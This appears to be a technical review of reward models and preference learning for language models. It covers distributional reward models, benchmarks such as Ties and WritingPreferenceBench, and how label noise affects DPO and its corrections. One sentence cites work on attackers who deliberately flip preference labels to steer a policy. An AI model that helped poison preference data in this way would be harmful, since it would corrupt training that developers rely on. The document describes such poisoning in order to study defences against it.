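Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict two numbers for each answer: a mean μ, and a standard deviation s that describes how widely people's valuations differ. The chance that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On HH-RLHF, such a model attributed 89% of the variation in value to the answers themselves when it learned from the helpfulness labels alone, and 77% for the harmlessness labels. For the pooled data the figure fell to 53%, so the model had registered the conflict although nothing in its input identified the two kinds of label.

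The version that Zhang and colleagues trained also uses ties and preference strength. It draws the difference in value between two answers from a normal distribution and counts a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. If the mean difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% significant preferences for each answer. A Bradley–Terry model would predict a 50% chance of preferring either answer in both cases.

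This version reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred answer as often as the single-score models did. A related model, which predicts how annotators will distribute their scores from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These results are clearly better than guessing, but even the best model is wrong in more than a third of comparisons between a diverging pair and an agreed pair.

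The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which uses only the direction of each vote, did worse in the same test, with an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and the right answer in only 53.3% of pairs. Part of the reason may be that such votes cannot determine both the means and the standard deviations. Doubling all of them leaves the fraction in the formula above unchanged, so a gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts the same 84% preference as a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of 2. The fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 remove this ambiguity, because doubling everything would change the predicted number of ties.

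Fang and colleagues fix the scale differently, by adding two labels to each answer that record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one, its mean must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. Chances of 69% and 31% would imply the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

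They took these labels from existing reward models and language-model judges. With labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reward model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model with soft labels. On PPE-P it scored slightly lower, at 58.2% against 59.3%. Some of the gain on RewardBench may therefore come from what the judge knows about good answers. The judge gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show how much people's opinions differ.

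A mean and a standard deviation also describe ratings poorly when annotators split into two opposing camps. If half of the annotators give an answer 1 and the other half give it 5, a normal distribution fitted to their ratings centres on 3, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that 24.3% of answers in HelpSteer2 received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The paper's reward model samples many scores for each answer, and these scores can form several separate clusters. They did so for 63.2% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point.

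### One policy for everybody

One reply to the complaint about Borda counts is that any training method will disappoint somebody, because developers usually train one policy for all users and it has to answer each prompt somehow. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) supports part of this reply, arguing that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions. Replacing the Borda count therefore means choosing another rule, and the alternatives also have drawbacks. Majority rule would disregard the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. Weighting people by the strength of their preferences would help those students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

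The reply shows that some compromise is necessary, but not that the usual one is good. Training can also turn a moderate compromise into a one-sided policy. For the three-to-one vote, training multiplies the odds of A by e^(gap/β), which is 3^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy favours A by three to one, matching the annotators' vote. If β is 0.1, the odds are 59,049 to one, and the policy almost never gives the answer the fourth annotator chose. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related objection that methods that account for diverse preferences lose that diversity if they end by selecting a single target.

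For underspecified prompts, the policy can often avoid the compromise by asking what the user meant or by answering several readings at once. Whether it learns to ask depends on the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues had a language-model judge score answers to underspecified prompts out of 10. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and requests for clarification averaged 6.94. In WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, they also found six underspecified prompts among the most divisive ones where some model had asked a clarifying question. That response lost in five of the six cases. Some users may prefer a broad answer over a clarifying question, so the lower scores are not necessarily errors, but a policy trained on them would learn to ask less often.

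## Questions with many good answers: three tests of reward models

Benchmarks usually test whether a reward model picks the right answer, but an open-ended prompt has no single right answer. Malik and colleagues therefore tested whether a reward model scores equally good answers about equally. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each answer and compared the averages with evaluators' scores. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) selected pairs of creative texts in which trained annotators saw a clear difference in quality, and checked whether reward models preferred the same text as the annotators.

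### Seven colours, one reward

Malik and colleagues' test, Ties, is a set of 102 prompts in RewardBench 2. They wrote the prompts by hand with some help from AI models. Each prompt, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", comes with several right answers and several wrong ones. A prompt can have more than 20 answers, according to the benchmark's instructions as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

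The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must get a higher reward than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. Here are invented rewards from three reward models, with the gap measured from the lowest right answer to the highest wrong one:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
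| Green (right) | 7.8 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Violet (right) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Pink (wrong) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Model A meets both conditions. Model B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it scores red 2.5 points above violet and violet only 0.5 points above pink. Training on these scores would push a policy much harder to say "red" instead of "violet" than to avoid saying "pink". Model C ranks a wrong answer above a right one and fails both conditions.

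Ties comes close to measuring reward error directly. Its right answers are equally good, so any spread in their rewards is error. Ties compares that spread with the gap between right and wrong answers, so doubling all the rewards doesn't change the result. The gap variance of Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models had no such basis for comparison.

The final score is a weighted combination of the two conditions. Malik and colleagues don't give the weights, so a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean that a model passed on 80% of the prompts. Among the leading models in their paper, scores on Ties range from 67.2 to 90.6. If the score were a simple pass rate, a score of 80 on 102 prompts would have a standard error of about 4 points. A difference of 2 or 3 points between two models means little, but the 23-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is too large to be chance.

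A high score elsewhere doesn't guarantee a high score on Ties. The model with the highest average scored 98.4% on Focus, the domain where the wrong answers stray from the question, but 81.2 on Ties. Some other models from the paper, all released by mid-2025, show how far the two results can diverge:

| Model | Average over six domains | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 97.6 | 76.5 |
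| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 92.1 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

Apart from URM-LLaMa, these are general language models acting as judges. On Ties, a judge rates each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues found that judges often give several answers the same rating. This can help, because a judge that gives every right answer 10 and every wrong answer 1 has no spread among the right ones. An ordinary reward model gives a score with many decimal places, so it nearly always scores two right answers differently. The two kinds of evaluator are therefore not quite comparable on this test.

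Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork, using several base models. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties after training on Tulu, 56.0 after Skywork and 87.6 after both. Evidently, a reward model can learn to spot irrelevant answers without learning to score equivalent ones alike, since one built on Tulu 8B SFT and trained on Skywork scored 93.7 on Focus but only 57.5 on Ties.

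The effect of repeated training on the same data depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. At a moderate rate, going from one pass through the Tulu data to three raised the Ties score from 51.7 to 58.2. At a rate about seven times as high, it lowered the score from 40.3 to 31.1. The drop looks like overfitting, but it wasn't specific to open-ended prompts, because the average over all six domains also fell, from 55.6 to 49.8.

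The reward model that scored 31.1 did little harm in reinforcement learning. The policy trained with it averaged 60.2 over nine benchmark tasks, up from 54.1 before training. Eight better-scoring reward models with the same kind of base model and suitable training prompts produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. A low Ties score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse policy on standard benchmarks. Always naming red when asked for a colour of the rainbow doesn't lower a chatbot's score on a mathematics test. If there is any harm, it would be a loss of variety, which these averages don't measure.

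### Twenty-five ratings for every answer

Malik and colleagues could count the right answers because their prompts are very simple. For most open-ended requests, such as one for a poem, nobody can list the right answers in advance. Jiang and colleagues therefore began with real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of 37,426 short English requests, GPT-4o classified 26,070 as open-ended, such as "Write a metaphor about time". The resulting dataset is called Infinity-Chat. Ambiguous requests were reworded when it was built, so its prompts are open-ended but few are underspecified.

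Jiang and colleagues took 15 answers to each of 50 prompts and asked 25 people to rate every answer from 1 to 5, which produced 18,750 ratings. They also formed ten pairs of answers per prompt and collected 25 comparisons of each pair, or 12,500 in total. Twenty-five judgements give a much better estimate of how people's opinions are split than the three to five per pair in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

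They compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models that were not prompted to judge. The last group's scores came from perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model. Scores from all three groups matched human ratings less closely for answers of similar quality and for answers on which annotators disagreed.

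Jiang and colleagues measured agreement with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In the main text they call it Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, but in the captions of the corresponding charts they call it Spearman's, which compares only the ranks. They do not resolve this contradiction, but the main difficulty in interpreting the results applies to both measures.

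The appendix gives results for each evaluator. For the perplexity scores of Qwen2.5-72B, a language model from Alibaba, the correlations with the average human rating were as follows:

| Answers included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 750 | 0.380 |
| 16% with the most disagreement | 123 | 0.152 |
| 14% | 105 | 0.028 |
| 12% | 90 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 75 | −0.032 |
| 4% | 30 | −0.197 |

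The smaller groups are weak evidence that the correlation vanishes and then turns negative. With 123 answers, a correlation of 0.152 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.32. With 30 answers, chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.197 even if the true correlation were zero. Going from 16% to 14% removed only 18 answers, but the correlation fell from 0.152 to 0.028.

Other models have similar results. For example, the correlation for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini falls from 0.381 to 0.193 on the same 123 answers. The similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all the models scored the same answers and their scores were compared with the same human averages. If those answers happen to be unusual, that could affect every model's correlation.

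### A lower correlation from the same error

Jiang and colleagues conclude that evaluators are less well calibrated where answers are similar in quality or people disagree. But a correlation depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how large the evaluator's errors are. If the reward is r = f + e and the error is unrelated to the true value, then

correlation between r and f = √(signal share)

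The two prompts discussed earlier had true-value variances of 4 and 0.25, with an error variance of 1 in both cases. Their signal shares were 0.8 and 0.2, so the correlations are 0.89 and 0.45. Although the error variance is the same, the evaluator's correlation is half as high on the second prompt because that prompt's answers are closer together in true value.

Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, a university entrance test predicts grades less well among admitted students than it would among all applicants, because the university has rejected those with low scores.

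The method for selecting answers of similar quality restricts the range by construction. Jiang and colleagues used Tukey's fences, a rule that discards values lying too far outside the middle half of the data. In its strictest form here, it discards any answer whose value lies more than half the width of that middle half beyond its edges. If average ratings followed a normal distribution, this would keep 82% of the answers and reduce their standard deviation to 69% of its original size. The expected correlation in the narrower group is

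new correlation = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

where ρ is the original correlation and u is the new standard deviation as a fraction of the old one. With ρ = 0.38 and u = 0.69, the result is 0.27. The correlation would therefore fall by more than a quarter with no change in the evaluator.

Selecting answers with high disagreement also restricts the range of average ratings, though less obviously. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero if everybody gives the same rating and highest if all five ratings are equally common. If five of the 25 people give each rating from 1 to 5, the average is 3. An answer can only average 4.8 if at least 20 people give it a 5, so its entropy is low. The most contested answers must therefore have averages nearer the middle of the scale.

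By the same formula, a narrower spread of averages could explain the whole fall from 0.380 to 0.152 for Qwen2.5-72B, with no change in the evaluator's error, if the standard deviation of the averages for the 123 contested answers were 37% of the original. If sampling error caused part of the fall, the spread would not need to narrow as much.

The human average is also less precise when people disagree. If 20 people rate an answer 5 and five rate it 4, the standard error of the average is 0.08 points. If the 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, it is 0.28 points. If the true averages of a set of such contested answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, even an evaluator that gave exactly those true averages would correlate at only about 0.73 with the averages of 25 ratings.

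For pairs of answers, Jiang and colleagues used a different measure of disagreement:

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the ties) / all votes

If 12 people prefer one answer, 12 prefer the other and one calls a tie, the disagreement is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if all 25 people call a tie. The measure therefore gives its highest value both to pairs that split people into two camps and to pairs that everybody finds equally good. In both cases the average human preference is close to zero, so range restriction applies here too.

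The main analysis does not correct for range restriction. Jiang and colleagues repeated it with other ways of selecting the answers and got consistent results, but any method that selects answers of similar quality narrows the range of quality.

The 25 ratings would allow a better test. Researchers could split the annotators into two groups and calculate how well the groups' average ratings correlate, both for all answers and for the contested ones. If this correlation fell as much on contested answers as the evaluator's did, the evaluator would have no particular weakness on them. Researchers could also take answers to the same prompt that people rate about equally and measure how much a reward model's scores for them vary, which would extend the idea of Ties to real requests.

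Comparing answers within each prompt would also solve a problem with the correlations for single answers. These correlations pool all 750 answers from 50 prompts, so offsets that differ from prompt to prompt can lower them, although such offsets don't affect training. The comparisons of pairs avoid this problem.

Range restriction weakens the claim that evaluators make larger errors on similar answers, but the low correlations still matter for training. If the answers to a prompt are close in quality, the signal share is low even when the evaluator's errors are no larger than usual. Other results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is common. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 25 language models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Random answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but in 79% of cases the average similarity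 among one model's answers to one prompt exceeded 0.8. For the metaphor about time, the answers from all 25 models formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Similar texts can differ in quality, since one wrong word can spoil a poem. But when a policy writes 50 similar poems about a river, the evaluator has few real differences in quality to detect.

### Creative writing with the mistakes removed

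Ying and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which people see a clear difference in quality but neither text contains an obvious mistake. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The tasks are detailed. For example, one task is to write a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator that begins with its sound, smell and appearance. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each task, and an automatic filter removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the instructions.

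Three annotators then scored each remaining response from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too different. In English, the preferred responses averaged 2.9 and the others 1.6.

Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the matching is loose. Preferred English responses average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. Some very long responses raise the average for the preferred group, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. A reward model could therefore gain some accuracy just by scoring longer texts higher.

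The models tested were four scalar reward models, which directly output a number, and three reasoning reward models, which write an explanation before giving a verdict. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
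| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The eight results for scalar models average 52.7%, which Ying and colleagues describe as statistically indistinguishable from chance. That description is misleading for RM-Mistral-7B, which scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs. This is nearly nine standard errors above 50%, so the model does detect something the annotators valued. Most of the other scalar results are within about two standard errors of 50%.

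Ying and colleagues compare an average of 52.7% for scalar models, taken over four models and two languages, with 81.8% for reasoning models, which is the best result of a single model in its better language. The six results for reasoning models average 64.6%. That is 12 points above the scalar average, less than half the 29-point difference they present.

The results also don't show that reasoning causes the improvement. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B also reasons before judging and has the same nominal size as the best model, but it was 25 points less accurate in English. RM-Mistral-7B, which writes no explanation, did better in English than one reasoning model and about as well as another. The differences in accuracy may come from the underlying language models or their training data.

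Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those designed for reasoning had no consistent advantage. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs, almost four standard errors below guessing. Random errors wouldn't produce such a result, so the judge probably had a consistent bias towards some quality that the annotators disliked.

### Eleven poems and a repeated row

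Ying and colleagues also conclude that reward models are highly unstable across genres, with accuracies from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where AceMath-7B scored 18.2% (2 out of 11) and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8% (9 out of 11).

One can reconstruct the number of Chinese pairs in each genre from the percentages. Sizes of 120, 105, 47, 184, 109, 11, 11 and 13 add up to 600 and reproduce the scalar models' results to within rounding. Poetry and scripts have 11 pairs each, and role-playing has 13. Ying and colleagues state that every writing category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but this cannot be true of Chinese poetry, which is a category of its own.

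A model that guesses on 11 pairs gets two or fewer right 3.3% of the time, and nine or more right equally often. If all four scalar models were guessing, there would be a 24% chance that at least one of them got such an extreme result in poetry alone. Even if a model's true accuracy were 50% in every genre, small samples would produce a standard deviation of about 9.9 points across the eight Chinese genres. Ying and colleagues report standard deviations that average 10.0 for the four scalar models, so the apparent instability in Chinese is about what guessing would produce.

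The English genres are larger, but Ying and colleagues report almost identical results for two scalar models. AceMath-7B scored 48.0% on functional documents, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 49.0%. The two models scored the same in each of the other seven genres, from 59.6% on non-fiction down to 21.7% on scripts.

AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, and the other model is a general reward model nearly four times its size. They are very unlikely to agree to the decimal place on seven of eight genres. One row is probably a copying error, although the table alone doesn't show which.

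Leaving out one of the two matching rows raises the scalar average only from 52.7% to 53.5%, but the match affects other claims more. Ying and colleagues write that three of the four scalar models fall below 50% in their weaker language, although their table shows this only for the two with matching rows. These rows also contain the lowest English results for any scalar model, 33.9% for fiction and 21.7% for scripts. The claim that a 27-billion-parameter model does no better than smaller ones depends on results that may belong to another model.

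The two remaining scalar models vary less by genre. Across the five larger English genres, RM-Mistral-7B ranges from 54.8% to 65.2% and Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B from 49.0% to 60.6%. Sampling error could account for much of this variation. The evidence that scalar models do poorly on creative writing overall is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do much worse in some genres than in others.

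### What counts as correct

An accuracy of 52.7% means the reward models and the annotators chose the same text barely more than half the time. Whether the models were wrong depends on how reliable the labels are. The rule that two of three annotators must agree excludes only some pairs with ties, because two of three people always prefer the same text if nobody gives the two equal scores.

Suppose that 60% of readers would prefer text A to text B, and that the label is the majority vote of three randomly chosen readers. The label would favour A 65% of the time, so a reward model that always ranked the more popular text higher would agree with the labels on only 65% of such pairs. It would agree on 78% if 70% of readers preferred A, and on 97% if 90% did. The highest possible accuracy is therefore below 100%, and it falls as readers become more evenly divided.

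The required score difference makes the labels more reliable than a bare majority would, because it excludes many slight preferences. A pair can still pass when one annotator disagrees. For example, if two annotators favour A by two points and the third favours B by one, the average difference is one point. But the English labels, at least, can't be mostly noise, because RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B predicted 81.8% of them correctly.

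Predictable labels may still reflect a particular taste. Four people annotated all the English texts after eight hours of training with a rubric that rewards originality and penalises predictable writing. A user who wants a conventional thank-you letter might reasonably prefer the response that these annotators scored lower. The benchmark measures agreement with a few trained readers, whose preferences may differ from those of the annotators whose choices trained the reward models, so a reward model that disagrees with a label is not always wrong.

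### The same reward model on different questions

Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B is one of the few reward models with results on both RewardBench 2 and WritingPreferenceBench. It picked the right answer from four in 96.2% of RewardBench 2's Focus cases and 93.3% of its safety cases, but it agreed with the annotators on only 53.1% of WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on RewardBench 2 and 50% of the time on the writing pairs, so the difference in performance is greater than the difference in percentages. A single accuracy figure or error correction for this model would not fit both kinds of question.

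However, its reliability doesn't simply decline as prompts become more open. On RewardBench 2, it scored 74.1 on Ties, where prompts have many right answers, but it picked correctly in only 42.5% of the cases that tested precise instructions, where a program can check which answer is right. Differing tastes can't explain the difference, because the right answers are known in both sets.

The tests suggest that a reward can become unreliable in two ways. The answers may be so close in value that an ordinary error outweighs the difference between them, as with the colours of the rainbow and probably many of the answers in Infinity-Chat. The answers may also differ clearly, but in a quality that the reward model has not learned to recognise or weights differently, as with much of the creative writing. More precise scores would help in the first case, but in the second, repeating or averaging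 the same judgement would make a mistaken preference more consistent without correcting it.

None of the tests shows how reward models handle underspecified prompts. Jiang and colleagues included a step to reword ambiguous requests, Ying and colleagues used detailed instructions, and Malik and colleagues excluded underspecified requests from their safety tests because people disagree about how a model should respond.

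## Wrong labels in direct preference optimisation

In DPO, an evaluator's errors can change the policy directly, because the policy is trained on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Researchers have since tested how wrong labels affect it, mostly by deliberately reversing some of the labels and measuring how much worse the policy gets.

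### The loss and its gradient

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference policy. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains depends only on how much training has raised or lowered each answer's probability. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the difference in these implied rewards is the margin:

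m = β [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))]

The DPO loss is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty with the margin in place of the reward gap:

L(w, l) = −log σ(m)

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% chance that an annotator prefers w. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of w against l must grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to reach that margin. Small changes in the probabilities of individual tokens (words or parts of words) can produce this growth, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both answers are 100 tokens long, it is enough to make each token of w about 12% more probable and each token of l about 10% less probable.

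Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which the gradient gives:

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

The bracket sets the direction of the update, which raises the probability of w and lowers that of l. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair by the probability that the current policy's implied rewards assign to the opposite label. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.1 when the label's implied probability is 90%, and 0.9 when it is 10%. The factor β scales all updates equally.

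As in reward-model training, a label that contradicts the current fit gets more weight, whether the label is right or wrong. In this example, it gets nine times the weight of a label that the policy already fits.

### A single label has no finite optimum

Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows, so no finite margin minimises it. The same is true of the reward gap when a reward model is trained on majority labels. DPO computes the margin from the policy's probabilities, so a perfect fit would reduce the probability of the rejected answer to zero.

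Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty doesn't prevent the policy from overfitting to preference labels. A label treated as certain implies an unlimited difference in reward, which outweighs a penalty of any fixed strength. Raising β, which sets that strength, slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit how far it goes. A wrong label therefore moves the policy towards the worse response, also without limit.

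In practice the margin stays finite because its growth slows as the weight σ(−m) shrinks, and because developers eventually stop training. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO quickly increased the margin during training while lowering the probability of both answers, which the loss allows because it depends only on the difference between them. The researchers used early stopping and an outside judge to choose the best of the last four versions saved before answers to validation prompts began to exceed the length limit.

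Azar and colleagues' own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logarithm with a square. In the notation used here, its loss is

L_IPO = (m − ½)²

The best margin is now ½, and training pulls the policy back if it overshoots. At that margin, with β = 0.1, the odds of w against l have grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If many people label the same pair and a share p of them prefer w, the best margin is p − ½. A wrong label still pulls the margin towards −½, so IPO limits the damage from each error but does not remove it.

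### Why random flips do any harm

Suppose that a share p of annotators truly prefer w, and that each label has a probability ε, the flip rate, of being reversed by accident. The share of recorded labels that favour w is then

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as the flip rate is below ½, q is on the same side of ½ as p, so random flips make a preference look weaker without reversing it. If p is 0.9, the best DPO margin without flips is 2.2. A flip rate of 20% lowers q to 0.74 and the margin to 1.05, and a flip rate of 40% lowers them to 0.58 and 0.32.

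Uniform random flips also preserve the ranking of several answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count. Flipping labels at a uniform rate ε multiplies every count by 1 − 2ε and adds ε, which leaves the order unchanged. With unlimited data, such flips would do little more than keep the policy closer to the reference policy, and a developer could undo much of that by lowering β.

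Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the signal in each label by 1 − 2ε but does not shrink the random variation of a single label, so the number of labels needed for a given precision grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². A flip rate of 10% requires 1.6 times as many labels, 20% requires 2.8 times, 30% requires 6.3 times and 40% requires 25 times. By this measure, 10,000 pairs with 40% of their labels reversed are about as informative as 400 clean pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound with the 1/(1 − 2ε)² factor for a corrected version of DPO, assuming a simple class of policies and a reference policy whose answers cover the relevant features well.

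Averaging out wrong labels also requires the policy to treat similar pairs alike. A large language model has enough parameters to fit individual labels, and once it does, the right labels on similar pairs no longer offset a reversed one. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this by running DPO for three passes over a public safety dataset. A small share of the pairs produced more and more of the gradient in each batch, while accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell. Memorising would produce this pattern, but updates can also become concentrated when a policy has learned the easy pairs and only the hard ones are left, so the measurement doesn't show that the influential labels were wrong.

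Flips that depend on the content of the answers are more dangerous than random ones, because more data does not average them out. Suppose annotators like long answers. They choose wrongly 5% of the time when the better answer is longer, and 60% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the average flip rate is 32.5%, which is below one half. Yet the longer answer wins most comparisons in both cases, so a policy trained on these labels will learn to write long answers whether or not the length helps. Flips can also be deliberate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who reverses selected labels to steer the policy towards a target, whereas random mistakes would partly cancel out.

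### Two corrections for a known flip rate

The simplest correction is to stop treating labels as certain. Mitchell proposed this in a 2023 note under the name conservative DPO (cDPO), and statisticians know it as label smoothing. If the assumed flip rate is ε, each label counts as 1 − ε of a vote for the recorded winner and ε of a vote for the loser:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w)

The weight in the gradient changes from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε. It reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so the optimal margin m for a pair labelled once is now finite. With an assumed error rate ε of 10%, training raises the margin to 2.2 and lowers any larger margin.

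cDPO limits how far the policy can follow any one label, but it does not undo the effect of flips. If q is the share of recorded labels that favour w, the smoothed labels favour it with a share of (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q). This is the formula for flipping labels at random, applied a second time. For a true preference of 0.9 and a flip rate of 20%, the recorded share is 0.74 and the smoothed share is 0.64. The best margin falls from 2.2 to 1.05 because of the flips and then to 0.59 because of the correction.

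Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that equals the clean loss on average. Call the clean loss of a pair A and its loss with the label reversed B, and look for two numbers a and b such that the combination a·L(w, l) + b·L(l, w) averages to A. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε, in which case the combination equals aA + bB. It is wrong with probability ε, in which case the combination equals aB + bA. The average is

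[(1 − ε)a + εb] A + [(1 − ε)b + εa] B

The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), and so the loss of robust DPO (rDPO):

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

The only difference from cDPO, apart from the scale, is the minus sign. Where cDPO adds a fraction of the opposite vote, rDPO subtracts it. The share of votes that the policy learns to match becomes

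(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

which equals the true preference p if the assumed flip rate is right. In the example above, (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 is 0.9.

The correction works only on average. For a single pair, the gradient weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never falls below the second term. At an assumed flip rate of 40%, that term is 2, whereas the weight in ordinary DPO is always below 1. Every label then moves the policy strongly in its own direction, even after the policy fits that label. The loss on a pair labelled once has no lower bound. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO follows a reversed label more aggressively than DPO does. They rely on correct labels outnumbering reversed ones, so that the net update has the right direction and size.

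The rDPO loss is a noisy estimate because it contains large terms that cancel. Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula implies that, for a pair with a margin of 2, label flips add a standard deviation of 0.75 to the loss at a flip rate of 10% and 4.9 at 40%. Memorising individual labels would do more harm with rDPO than with DPO, because the correction only works when the loss is averaged over labels, and memorisation prevents that.

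### One assumed rate for unequal prompts

Both corrections use one flip rate for the whole dataset. Suppose half of the prompts are clear, with a flip rate of 2%, and half are ambiguous, with a flip rate of 40%. The average is 21%, so a developer who measured it perfectly would set ε to 0.21. Suppose also that the true preference for the better answer is 0.9 on every prompt.

| | Clear prompts | Ambiguous prompts |
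|---|---|---|
| True preference | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Flip rate | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Share of recorded labels favouring the better answer | 0.884 | 0.58 |
| Share after the rDPO correction with ε = 0.21 | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| Best margin, true preference | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Best margin, DPO | 2.03 | 0.32 |
| Best margin, cDPO with ε = 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Best margin, rDPO with ε = 0.21 | none | 0.57 |

On the clear prompts, rDPO's target preference is 1.16. No margin can produce a preference above 1, so training pushes the policy without limit, and the average push never falls below 0.16. On the ambiguous prompts, the corrected preference of 0.64 is still much too weak, and the margin is about a quarter of what it should be. Ordinary DPO gets the clear prompts nearly right and the ambiguous ones badly wrong. The correction improves the ambiguous prompts a little but leaves the clear ones with no finite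 optimum.

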